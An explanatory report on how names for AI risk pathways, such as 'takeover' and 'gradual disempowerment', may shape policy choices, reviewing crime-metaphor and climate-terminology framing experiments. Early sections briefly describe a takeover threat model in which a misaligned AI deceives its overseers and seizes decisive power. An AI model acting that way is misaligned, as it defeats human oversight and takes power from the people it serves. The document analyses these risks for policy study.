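# How the labels given to AI risk pathways affect what policymakers think can be done

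## What a label can change in a policy decision

Researchers and campaigners who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have short names for the ways it could go wrong, such as "takeover", "loss of control" and "gradual disempowerment". Policymakers often hear the name before the argument behind it. Suppose a minister tells one official to prepare for an "AI takeover" and another to prepare for "gradual disempowerment". The first official will probably think of the defence and interior ministries, a deadline that depends on the next powerful model, and tools such as security testing and emergency shutdown. The second may think of the labour and finance ministries, a schedule measured in decades, and taxes and employment statistics.

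That contrast is a guess, because no published experiment seems to have given these two labels to policymakers, or to anyone else, and compared the answers. There is theory about wording and policy, along with many experiments on other subjects and a few on AI.

### Labels, frames and pathways

A *pathway* is a sequence of events by which AI could lead to catastrophe or to a lasting loss of human influence. A *label* is the short name for a problem, and a *description* is the longer text that explains it. Labels and descriptions do not match one to one. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the label "gradual loss of control" for a flowchart of gradual disempowerment, in which AI becomes more capable and more widely used, people lose their paid work, and without pay they cannot afford to survive. "Loss of control" on its own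 usually means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be very costly or impossible, but definitions differ.

A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that makes some causes and remedies more prominent than others. A *metaphor* is an implied comparison between two unlike things. "Takeover" is at least partly a metaphor, since most people know the word from coups and company purchases. "Gradual disempowerment" makes no particular comparison, but it is still a frame because the adjective stresses the pace, and the noun stresses who loses power and leaves out who gains it.

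Writers on AI policy use words like "metaphor" and "analogy" loosely. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, an Institute for Law & AI review of AI metaphors, treats the two as more or less interchangeable. In *Narrative Frames*, Daniel Stone (2026) argues that inconsistent definitions have made studies of political metaphor hard to compare. He proposes a standard list of 49 frames, which he drew from a database of 685 metaphors and checked against 82 earlier studies.

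*Takeover* is a pathway in which AI systems seize power from humans, usually all at once. In the standard version, a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from what people want) acts to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after deceiving the people who oversee it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) says that this scenario and deliberate misuse have motivated most work on existential risk from AI, including methods for keeping AI systems honest and tests for dangerous capabilities.

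*Gradual Disempowerment* describes an alternative pathway, in which people lose power without anyone seizing it and without any AI system having to plan it. The paper argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI fills those roles better and more cheaply, that need disappears and people lose much of their leverage. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what voters want, and companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against protections for them.

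Kulveit and colleagues think the gradual pathway needs substantially different policies, of four kinds: measuring how much influence humans still have, preventing AI from accumulating too much, strengthening human control over key institutions, and keeping whole social systems in line with human interests. So an official who chooses different policies after hearing a different label has not necessarily made a mistake. The mistake to look for is a *false inference*, a belief about a pathway that its label causes and its proponents' own account contradicts. For example, someone might assume that a gradual process must end mildly, when Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in human extinction.

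### Five things a label might change

"Labels matter" could mean at least five things, and each needs its own question.

| What might change | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Concern | Ask how worried the person is about the problem |
| Beliefs about the cause | Ask who or what would bring it about |
| Remedy preference | Ask which policy in a given set the person would choose or rank higher |
| Perceived feasibility | Ask how likely it is that anyone can deal with the problem successfully |
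| Action | Watch what the person drafts, funds, signs or votes for |

For the first four, a *framing effect* is the difference in answers between people randomly assigned to see different presentations of the same issue. Measuring an effect on action also requires observing behavior, because people do not always do what they say they will.

The five do not always follow from one another. Alarm may not lead to a diagnosis, a diagnosis to a remedy, or a remedy to a vote. An official who finds "takeover" terrifying may conclude that nothing could stop a hostile superhuman machine, so concern rises while perceived feasibility falls. Another may favour a licensing scheme simply because the department handles licensing, whatever the cause of the problem.

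The political scientist Shanto Iyengar built a theory of public opinion on the difference between responsibility for causing a problem and responsibility for treating it. *How Citizens Think about National Issues* examines both kinds of responsibility across poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. The distinction also applies to AI, since a legislator can blame AI companies for displacing workers and still think the finance ministry has to fix the problem.

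In *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power*, a 2026 experiment on American health care, a narrative changed one outcome without detectably changing another. The roughly 1,580 participants were in a control group, a group that received the dominant narrative about the system's problems, or one of two groups that received counternarratives, one about unaffordability and one about complexity. The dominant narrative lowered people's intention to take part in social justice activities by 0.25 points compared with the control group. It did not detectably change how much they blamed patients (an average of 2.48 against 2.33, a gap that chance could easily produce). A study that measured only blame would therefore have missed the narrative's effect on intentions. The complexity counternarrative also seemed to lower intentions, by 0.18 points, though that result fell just short of the usual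 threshold for statistical significance. These are all stated intentions, so the experiment did not measure the fifth outcome.

A label's effect on perceived feasibility is easy to confuse with the effect of the description it is attached to, because descriptions of AI risks include judgments about what can be done. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. An official who despairs after reading that sentence is responding to the description, and would probably despair under any label.

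A label that persuaded governments that a pathway was unstoppable might help to make it so. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out how people will interpret AI and organise around it. The paper draws on the old sociological point that people respond to a situation as they understand it, and that their response can make the understanding true. For example, depositors who believe that a sound bank is failing withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The claim about labels is an inference from bank runs, and nobody has observed the effect with AI.

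### How wording could reach the remedy

Three older works give reasons to expect a name to influence a choice of policy. The most cited, *Framing* (1993) by the communication scholar Robert Entman, defines framing as picking out parts of a situation and making them easier to notice and remember, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame may promote all four or only some. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, in which a foreign civil war was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, their aggression was the wrong, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

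"AI takeover" easily fits all four of Entman's functions. The problem is that power changes hands, the cause is a machine with its own goals, the moral judgment is that the act is hostile, and the remedy is to prevent it or switch the machine off. "Gradual disempowerment" makes the problem clear enough, but it identifies no culprit and barely suggests a remedy. If Entman is right, it should therefore be a weaker guide to action than "AI takeover", and people may fill the gap with whatever remedy they already liked.

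Two of Entman's other points apply directly to labels. The first is that what a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. He notes that American coverage before the 1991 Gulf War presented a choice between immediate war and sanctions with war likely later, and hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option. The second point comes from the sociologist William Gamson. A single accepted term, such as "affirmative action", can carry a whole frame, and a speaker who then uses a different term may lose credibility or not be understood. That risk applies even when the new label is better. But Entman also warns that a frame in a text is not guaranteed to influence its readers. They bring their own ideas to it, and in the case of AI many of those ideas come from films.

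The political scientist Deborah Stone distinguishes four types of cause, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* sets out. Accidental causes are matters of fate, such as hurricanes. Intentional causes involve someone who knowingly did harm, like the cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of the danger. Inadvertent causes are the unwanted results of well-meant policies. For example, the No Child Left Behind Act aimed to close achievement gaps between American pupils, and schools responded by teaching to the test. Mechanical causes work through things that have no will of their own but are "designed, programmed, or trained ...".

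Gradual disempowerment is mostly an inadvertent story, in which companies and governments each act sensibly but their combined actions lead to disaster. Takeover is harder to classify. If the AI system counts as an agent with purposes, the story is intentional and the blame falls on the AI. If it counts as a product that somebody trained, the story looks mechanical, and attention moves to the developer. The choice matters a great deal because arguments over causal stories are, in Stone's words, "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility" (quoted in Warnement, 2015, *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*). Stone adds that such stories also identify certain people as the legitimate "fixers". A takeover story favours security agencies and the safety teams of AI companies for that role, while a disempowerment story favours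 legislatures and finance ministries.

However, a causal story does not determine policy. *Measles, Media and Memory* applies Stone's types to decades of newspaper coverage. It finds that journalists first treated measles as an accident of nature, later blamed people who did not understand the value of vaccines, and finally blamed those who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone associates intentional stories with conservative explanations, so the coverage became more conservative. Vaccination policy moved in the opposite direction, with more federal involvement and wider powers to require vaccination.

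Donald Schön's *Generative metaphor* (1993, first published in 1979) treats metaphor as a way of seeing that defines the problems people later try to solve. His best-known example is slum housing. An American judge had described one slum area as having a congenital disease, and the treatment for a disease is to remove it, so planners cleared the area and rebuilt. People who saw the same streets as a natural community wanted to protect and improve what was there.

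Schön thought a metaphor has the most power when nobody notices it. *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, a summary from the Union of International Associations, reports that he called this a "spell". His remedy was to state the metaphor explicitly and ask where it fits and where it does not. The warning sign is that both the problem and the solution feel obvious. Schön also held that facts cannot resolve a conflict between frames, since each side has already selected its facts. That seems too strong for AI, where evidence on whether companies are handing decisions to machines ought to influence people on both sides. His argument also rests on well-chosen cases, which show how a metaphor could steer policy but not how often one does.

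Expertise may not protect people from the influence of labels. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of news articles and social media posts about AI and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, in 2021 and again in 2023. The professionals also relied on frames, including to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society. But the study was exploratory and did not test whether a different frame would have led them to a different policy.

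### From metaphor to institution

Maas describes five stages of policymaking at which metaphors for technology have an influence. They affect what engineers build and investors fund, which academic fields study the effects, which of those effects reach the regulatory agenda, which policy tools seem natural to officials, and how legislators and courts treat the result. In his clearest example, the American military spoke of "cyberspace" for over a decade as a domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and outer space. If the internet is a domain of conflict, it makes sense for the armed forces to have a command for it. Maas credits the metaphor with expanding the military's role in cybersecurity and supporting the creation of US Cyber Command.

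A military that depended on computer networks might well have set up such a command even if another word had been used, and there is no way to test this. Maas himself cautions that the power of metaphors is not absolute, and cites an experiment on metaphors for crime in which the wording changed the size of the majority but not its choice.

His review is also one of the few works to connect wording with perceived feasibility. Whether people think of a digital technology as material or immaterial, centralised or decentralised, can affect whether they believe global regulation is possible. His catalogue of 55 analogies for AI includes one that closely resembles gradual disempowerment, "usurper of human decision-making authority", which he links to a slow surrender of human choice. But "usurper" suggests a seizure, which shows how easily a label from one pathway can be used to describe the other.

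### Same facts or different facts

Researchers use "framing" for two kinds of experiment, and results from one kind do not transfer straightforwardly to the other. In *equivalence framing*, the facts are identical and only the wording differs. Entman retells the classic example, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which participants choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as leading to 400 deaths, 22 percent chose it. It is hard to call this shift reasonable, since only the wording changed.

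*Emphasis framing* stresses different facts or values. According to the review article *News framing*, such a frame gives people a way to understand an issue by emphasising some of its elements over others. In Entman's example, a survey on AIDS, most people supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Both considerations are real, and a sensible person might give more weight to whichever one the question raised.

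Most comparisons between AI labels are of this second kind. "Takeover" and "gradual disempowerment" refer to different events, with different causes and perhaps different cures, whereas "200 saved" and "400 dead" out of 600 describe the same outcome. A policymaker who answered identically under both AI labels might have missed the difference. The closest to an equivalent pair is "gradual loss of control" and "gradual disempowerment", when both are used as titles for the same flowchart. If two groups of officials read that flowchart under different titles and chose different policies, the title alone would have caused the difference, which would be hard to justify. If one group read about a seizure of power and the other about displaced workers, their choices might differ for good reasons, and no one could tell how much of the difference was due to the label.

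## The crime experiments and the usual size of framing effects

The simplest way to separate the effect of a label from the effect of its description is to change one word and keep the rest of the text fixed. Psychologists have done this most thoroughly with crime, and people who claim that a metaphor can change policy usually cite their results. Those results are disputed, and the dispute gives a fair idea of how large the effect of one word can be.

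### A beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictional American city. One version described crime as a beast and the other as a virus. They first did *norming*, which means testing how a separate sample interprets the wording. They asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or a literal wild animal. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, for instance through vaccines and public education. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If people apply the same ideas to crime, those who read "virus" should favor improving schools and reducing poverty, while those who read "beast" should favor police and prisons.

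In the first experiment, 485 students read one of the two versions. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on Addison and "lurking" in every neighbourhood, and the other described it as a virus infecting the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the text was identical, including the figures, which showed reported crimes rising from 46,177 to more than 55,000 in three years and murders from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote in their own words what Addison should do.

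Two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. An answer counted as enforcement if it focused on police, courts or prisons, and as reform if it proposed looking for root causes or fixing things like schools and the economy. If an answer contained both kinds of suggestion, the coders put it in the category with clearly more suggestions, or gave each category half a point if the mix was even. The researchers dropped the roughly 6 percent of answers that contained no suggestion.

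Among students who read "beast", 74 percent proposed enforcement, compared with 56 percent of those who read "virus", a gap of 18 percentage points. Most students in both groups still proposed enforcement.

A second experiment, with 253 Americans recruited online, reduced the metaphor to one noun in the opening sentence. The gap hardly changed, with 71 percent favoring enforcement after "beast" and 54 percent after "virus". Nearly a third of the participants suggested only more police, which could mean arrests or prevention. When the researchers re-sorted these ambiguous answers using participants' replies to a question about what police officers in Addison are for, the gap grew to 22 points (59 percent against 37).

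When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 percent of participants in the first experiment and 7 percent in the second named the metaphor. Most chose the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions. Excluding the participants who named the metaphor did not change the results. The question was an imperfect test, since a word can influence someone without being the most influential part of a text. Still, if an official says a label made no difference to them, that is weak evidence that it didn't.

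Thibodeau and Boroditsky then tested how the metaphor influences readers. Some participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. This had no effect, with 64 percent of the "beast" group and 65 percent of the "virus" group favouring enforcement. Others read the one-word version and chose one of four subjects to investigate before advising the city. Forty percent of "beast" readers chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of "virus" readers. When the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the beginning, the gap disappeared (31 percent against 36, a difference that chance could easily produce). The researchers concluded that an early metaphor affects how people read what follows. For example, the report mentioned weakened "defense systems", which could suggest either a broken fence or a poor immune response. A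 label for an AI pathway usually comes early too, in the title of a paper or the name of a meeting.

Republicans were 8 points more likely than other participants to favour enforcement, while the metaphor made a difference of about 18 to 22 points. This comparison helped make the study famous, but it rests on modest samples. With fewer than 135 people per version, the 17-point gap in the one-word experiment is compatible with a true gap of between about 5 and 29 points.

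### Four experiments that found no effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that every participant had read one of the two metaphors, so no one could tell which one was influencing people. Nobody had asked participants for their views before they read the report. The report also contained other metaphors, such as a city "in good shape" that later "succumbed", which might have contributed to the effect.

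Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that called crime a "problem", and versions without the supporting metaphors. In two of their four experiments, they measured preferences before and after reading. Participants ranked a closed list of five policies, which Thibodeau and Boroditsky had introduced in a later study: street patrols, longer prison sentences, neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach, education reform with after-school programmes, and welfare with job creation. The first three counted as enforcement. Each person's top two choices gave a score from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement).

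The first experiment took place in the Netherlands, with 253 participants reading about a real city, Almere. The other three used Addison and had 259, 252 and 1,026 American participants. The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four. In the largest, the average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". When only first choices were counted, 53 percent of "beast" readers chose enforcement, compared with 55 percent of "virus" readers and 56 percent of "problem" readers. Removing the supporting metaphors made no difference either.

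The first three experiments were too small to settle the matter. The researchers calculated that each had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect, so they recruited a larger sample for the fourth and still found no effect.

Reading the report changed people's preferences, whichever noun it contained. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the American one. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime makes people want enforcement. A less troubling explanation is that the two questions were different. Before reading, people ranked policies for their country's top ten cities. Afterwards, they ranked them for one city where crime was rising fast, and it is reasonable to want more patrols there. On either explanation, the description had far more influence than the label. It moved the American average by 0.40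 points, while the widest gap between nouns in the largest experiment was 0.05.

### The argument over neighbourhood watches

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that one of the five options had changed its meaning. In 2011 they had people rate each policy on a scale from 0 (entirely reform) to 100 (entirely enforcement). Neighbourhood watch scored 59, just on the enforcement side. When they repeated the exercise in 2014, it scored 37, while the other four policies scored about the same as before. In the meantime, the economy had changed and incidents involving race and policing had become major news. If Americans now thought of neighbourhood watches as reform, Steen and colleagues had wrongly counted them as enforcement.

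This option had a large effect on the results. Among the people in Steen's largest experiment who read the original text with a metaphor, 31 percent ranked neighbourhood watch first, making it the most popular choice. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined this group with 526 new participants of their own. Under the old coding, "virus" readers appeared *more* inclined to enforcement than "beast" readers, the opposite of the prediction. Under the new coding, the results matched the prediction, with 34.0 percent of "beast" readers and 29.6 percent of "virus" readers choosing enforcement.

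They also ran an experiment without the troublesome option, in which 521 people chose between street patrols and education reform. Of the "beast" readers, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of the "virus" readers. This is the most useful result in the reply, because nobody disputes that patrols are enforcement and education reform is not.

The recoded result is less convincing. Thibodeau, Iyiewaure and Boroditsky (2015), in *Metaphors Affect Reasoning*, a conference paper on the same work, date the new ratings to December 2014, four months after Steen's team collected its data. The old rating came from only 35 people, so some of the apparent shift in opinion could be noise. The results for individual policies don't fit the theory very well either. Neighbourhood watch was the first choice of 32 percent of "virus" readers and 20 percent of "beast" readers, and the overall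 result depends on that one difference. "Virus" should have raised support most for welfare and job creation, which the raters judged the most reform-oriented policy, but 18 percent of "virus" readers chose it, compared with 24 percent of "beast" readers.

Whether the results are statistically significant also depends on the analysis. In a simple comparison of percentages, neither the 4.4-point gap in the combined data nor the 7.6-point gap in the two-option experiment quite reaches the usual threshold. The 4.4-point gap becomes significant in a model that adjusts for factors such as age and party. That model also allows the effect to differ by sex and estimates that nearly all of it occurs among women, although the difference between the sexes could be due to chance. For the 7.6-point gap, the researchers tested whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor, and 54.4 percent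 did, which was just enough to be significant.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky have a stronger objection to the use of "problem" as a neutral control. They asked 248 people to rate the phrases. "Crime is a problem" scored 58 out of 100 for how severe it made crime seem, while "beast" and "virus" both scored close to 80. "Horrific problem" matched them on severity, but people found it a much more ordinary thing to say. Replacing a metaphor with plain wording therefore also changes how severe or how ordinary the phrase sounds, and a comparison with "problem" cannot show which of the two metaphors is influencing people. But Steen and colleagues also compared "beast" directly with "virus" and found no difference, so this objection does not explain why they failed to reproduce the original finding.

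Someone choosing a name for an AI pathway can manage without a neutral word as a baseline. Every available name has some associations, and the practical question is how people's answers differ from one name to another. An experiment can measure that difference by randomly assigning which name each person sees.

### A small replication in German

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first Addison experiment, with its open question, on 115 students and graduates who read the report in German. The researchers left 30 participants out of the main analysis because their answers mixed reform and enforcement evenly. The other 85, unlike the Americans, proposed reform more often than enforcement (56 answers against 29). Among them, 19 of the 44 "beast" readers proposed enforcement (43 percent), compared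 with 10 of the 41 "virus" readers (24 percent).

The researchers called this a successful replication, but it barely qualifies as one. Their test was one-tailed, so it looked only for a difference in the predicted direction. When they followed the original procedure and included the mixed answers, the result was no longer significant. Splitting those answers equally between the two sides reduces the gap from 19 points to about 13. "Beast" was also an odd choice because German speakers rarely use the word for social problems.

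A summary may not be enough to judge how well the 2011 study has held up. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, omits Steen's four experiments. It lists the German experiment as the only replication and records it as successful on the basis of its abstract.

### What survives

The table gives the share of people who favoured enforcement in the main comparisons. The figures for Steen and colleagues include only first choices and use the old coding.

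| Experiment | Type of answer | "Beast" | "Virus" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, repeated metaphor | Own words | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| Same paper, one word | Own words | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| Same paper, one word | Subject to investigate | 40% | 22% | 18 |
| Same paper, one word at the end | Subject to investigate | 31% | 36% | −5 |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | List of five policies | 53% | 55% | −2 |
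| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, combined data, new coding | List of five policies | 34% | 30% | 4 |
| Same paper, without neighbourhood watch | Choice of two policies | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Christmann and Göhring, 2016, clear answers only | Own words | 43% | 24% | 19 |

The framing probably has an effect in the predicted direction, but for people choosing from a list it is more likely to be around 5 points than 18, and it could be zero. The larger and later samples show smaller gaps, which is common in psychology because a difference has to be big to count as significant in a small study.

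Thibodeau and Boroditsky's own later estimates contradict the claim that the metaphor matters more than party. Their 2015 paper put the effect of the metaphor at 5 to 7 points and the difference between Republicans and everyone else at 10 to 20, so the metaphor now seems to matter about half as much as party or less.

The format of the answer may explain part of the disagreement. The three experiments in which people wrote their own proposals all produced large gaps, at least under the researchers' preferred coding, while those that used lists of policies produced small gaps or none. A metaphor might affect which remedies people think of, but matter less when they are given the options. The experiment on what to investigate does not fit this explanation, because it offered a list and still produced an 18-point gap. Christmann and Göhring recommend comparing the two formats directly, which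 would be worth doing for AI labels too.

In a later, broader review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes, Thibodeau and colleagues (2024) conclude that linguistic framing is powerful but that its effects "are not inevitable", since people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others.

### How large framing effects usually are

Crime in Addison is only one case. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, statistically combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing (a meta-analysis). Across all contexts, they found medium-sized effects on people's political attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in more realistic experiments where frames competed.

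A "medium" effect is easier to understand as a difference in how many people give an answer. *Effect sizes in political science*, a comparison of meta-analyses, summarizes 408 effects from Amsalem and Zoizner's data as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The median is 0.13, and half of the effects lie between 0.06 and 0.24. If two equal groups answer a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly overall, a correlation of 0.13 means a gap of 13 percentage points, with 56.5 percent of one group saying yes and 43.5 percent of the other. The range from 0.06 to 0.24 means gaps of 6 to 24 points.

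A correlation of 0.1 is commonly considered small and 0.3 medium, so the middle value is closer to small. Amsalem and Zoizner's "medium" refers to effects on attitudes and emotions, whereas the 408 effects presumably also include the weaker effects found on behaviour and when frames compete.

The early Addison results would be towards the upper end of this range, and the later ones towards the bottom or below it. The smaller effect is more believable for a single noun, because "beast" gives people only a hint, while many framing experiments use emphasis framing, which gives them a new reason to hold an opinion. For example, a report on a hate group's rally might stress either free speech or public safety.

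The result on behaviour is a reason to doubt that a better label will lead to better policy. A frame may change concern or remedy preference without changing action. Most of what officials do also depends on budgets, legal powers and other people's agreement, which a survey experiment leaves out.

### What conversation does to a frame

In most framing experiments, people read something alone and answer at once, but policymakers usually talk to somebody first. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) studied how conversation affects framing, using opinions on limits to political donations in the United States. Supporters present the limits as a check on special interests, and opponents present them as a restriction on free speech.

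Druckman and Nelson expected that conversation among people who had all seen the same frame would strengthen its effect, while conversation in a mixed group would weaken it, because each person would hear the reasons behind the other view. As predicted, conversations that included conflicting perspectives eliminated the framing effect, but conversations among people with a common perspective left it unchanged. The researchers also found that framing effects in general tended to be short-lived.

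They had good reason to expect the result for mixed groups. In earlier work they describe, by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, people who saw only one frame for a hate-group rally moved towards that frame's position, while people who saw both went back to the opinions they would have held without any frame. The effect seems to disappear because people hear the other frame, which can happen in a conversation.

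This suggests that who discusses an AI risk may matter as much as what the risk is called. If a security team discusses "AI takeover" only among its own members, any effect the term has had on their preferences will probably remain. The effect may disappear if labour economists join and describe how people could lose influence without any seizure of power. Nobody has tested this with AI, and a mixed group would help only if its members were willing to disagree.

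Earlier studies disagreed about whether political knowledge protects people from framing effects. Druckman and Nelson argue that knowledge makes a new frame easier to use, and that the protection comes from already having an opinion. If they are right, a well-informed official who has never thought about gradual disempowerment would be especially easy to influence. This assumes that politicians and officials respond like ordinary citizens, which needs separate evidence.

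### What to expect from one word

Changing only the label, and not the description, should shift the share of people who choose a given policy from a list by between 0 and 8 percentage points. In a committee of twenty, that is one or two people at most, and quite possibly nobody. This could decide a close vote, but it will not move a committee from wanting emergency shutdown powers to wanting new taxes.

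AI labels could have larger effects than this. Crime is a familiar subject, and Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the topic. Christmann and Göhring mention that in their own work on German politics, metaphors influenced only people who knew little about the issue. Most people know far less about AI pathways than about crime. In real use, people also see a label repeatedly, usually with a supporting story, whereas participants in the Addison experiments saw the word once or twice. Thibodeau and Boroditsky expect larger shifts under those conditions, though their experiments did not test this.

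Other factors suggest smaller effects. AI companies, campaigners and government departments all promote their own terms, so a policymaker is likely to hear several, and competition between terms reduces framing effects. The effects also fade with time. If a minister hears "takeover" in March and signs a budget in October, the effect will have had seven months to fade, unless people kept repeating the word.

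A label probably has the most influence before anyone has written down the options. In the 2011 experiments, the noun changed what people proposed when they had to come up with their own ideas, and which subject they wanted to investigate. An official who hears "takeover" may ask for a briefing on security testing but not one on employment. Some alternatives may then be missing from the list when colleagues choose between policies.

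## Climate and pandemic labels

Scientists, editors and activists have argued for years over what to call climate change, much as people now argue over names for AI risks. In 2019 *The Guardian* adopted "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" in place of "climate change". Its editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, said the older phrase "sounds rather passive and gentle" for what scientists were describing, according to USC Price School's *Just say "climate change"*. Some activists expected more urgent words to bring faster action. Researchers have since tested that expectation. Unlike the crime studies, their studies used names already in public use, and most had larger samples.

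### Ten names for one problem

*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Van Bavel and colleagues, 2024) compared ten terms, from "greenhouse effect" and "carbon emissions" to "climate emergency" and "global boiling". Participants read a definition of climate change that used one of the terms, then answered questions about their willingness to act. In the first experiment, which covered 63 countries, 74 percent of participants were willing. The second repeated the test in the United States, where 57 percent were willing. The term made no difference in either experiment, whatever the participants' age, education or politics.

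Goldwert and colleagues ran a Bayesian analysis comparing how well "no effect" and "some effect" each predict the data. It strongly favoured no effect, so the null result does not seem to come from too small a sample.

The published abstract reports 6,132 participants across both experiments. Young (2025), in *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action*, a British Psychological Society news report, gives that number for the 63-country experiment alone, plus 1,601 for the American one. If the abstract is right, the international sample was about 4,500. Young adds that in the American experiment the term also had no effect on climate concern or support for policies such as carbon taxes.

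Hung and Bayrak (2020), in *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, got a similar result from a telephone survey of 1,892 people in Taiwan. About half were asked 13 questions that used the term "climate change", and the rest were asked the same questions with "climate crisis" instead. The average score for worry was 4.05 with "change" and 4.07 with "crisis". The average score for collective efficacy, the belief that people can deal with the problem together, was 4.28 with "change" and 4.27 with "crisis". None of the 13 differences was statistically significant. The largest was equivalent to a correlation of 0.04, compared with a median of 0.13 for political framing experiments.

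Critics of the term "climate crisis" worried that it would make people feel helpless. The overall scores don't support that worry, although Hung and Bayrak found a small drop in collective efficacy (from 4.33 to 4.18) among people with a hierarchical view of society. They also found that men reported talking about the "crisis" less often than about "change", and they concluded that the word can backfire with some groups. But they made 130 comparisons (13 questions in ten subgroups) and found eight significant results, when chance alone would produce six or seven. The question about conversations has another problem, because a man who often discusses climate change might truthfully answer that he seldom discusses "the climate crisis".

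Another experiment, described by the environmental news site Grist, also compared "crisis" and "emergency" with the usual terms. Neither word changed how people felt, how much they favoured climate policies or how much they thought acting would help. The last measure is close to perceived feasibility, so this is the second experiment in which a more alarming name barely changed what people thought was possible.

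### Names that people do not recognise

One large study did find that the name affected people's concern. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to answer questions about "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". "Climate change" and "global warming" caused the most concern and "climate justice" the least. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" fell in between and did not make the problem seem more urgent.

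According to the USC Price School press release, 91 percent of Democrats were concerned about "climate change" and 71 percent about "climate justice". The figures were 74 and 46 percent among independents, and 37 and 23 percent among Republicans. Using "climate justice" instead of "climate change" therefore lowered concern by 14 to 28 points, much more than the crime experiments would suggest for a one-word change. Party made a bigger difference, with concern about "climate change" 54 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

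Support for climate policies varied much less, although it too was lowest for "climate justice". Bruine de Bruin and colleagues called this a reason to "temper the conclusion that climate terms matter", in a passage quoted in Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025). The policy questions measured how much people wanted climate action without making them choose between kinds of action, so they cannot show whether "climate emergency" would lead people to prefer, say, emergency powers to a carbon tax.

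The researchers' main explanation is familiarity. Close to 90 percent of participants knew "climate change" and "global warming", but only 33 percent knew "climate justice", and people who did not know a term generally expressed less concern about it. The experiment could not prove that unfamiliarity was the cause, because it did not randomly assign who knew each term. People who have never heard of "climate justice" may be less concerned because they follow climate news less. The term also names a goal, while the other four name a problem, and it is odd to ask people how concerned they are about climate justice if they have never heard of it.

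Blyler, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Do low-income groups respond more positively to "climate justice"*, tested whether the term works better on the people it is meant to help. They surveyed 1,048 residents of Los Angeles County, which leans Democratic and suffers regular fires, floods and heat waves. Even among residents with low incomes, "climate justice" was the least familiar of the same five terms and drew the least concern, urgency and policy support. Only 36 percent of all respondents knew it well, according to Word In Black's *Why Climate Justice Isn't Resonating in Communities Most at Risk* (2026).

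USC Schaeffer's *'Climate Justice' Is Unfamiliar in Hard-Hit Neighborhoods*, a summary by two of the researchers, mentions a Yale study in which only a third of Americans had heard of climate justice, but more supported it than opposed it after reading a description. Definitions may also explain why Goldwert and colleagues found no differences. Their participants all read one, so even someone who had never seen the phrase "global boiling" knew what it referred to.

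During the Los Angeles fires in January 2025, a writer for Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, objected that people do not always read past a label to the description. The writer argued that attention spans are short and that the words "climate change" alone do not connect a disaster to its cause. The objection is fair, but it supports writing a better first sentence more than choosing a new name, because a name that most people don't know cannot make the connection either.

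People can also recognise a term without understanding it. *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier finding that the public systematically misread eight terms common in United Nations climate reports. Two of them, "tipping point" and "abrupt change", are made of ordinary words that almost everyone has heard.

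### War, races and approaching disasters

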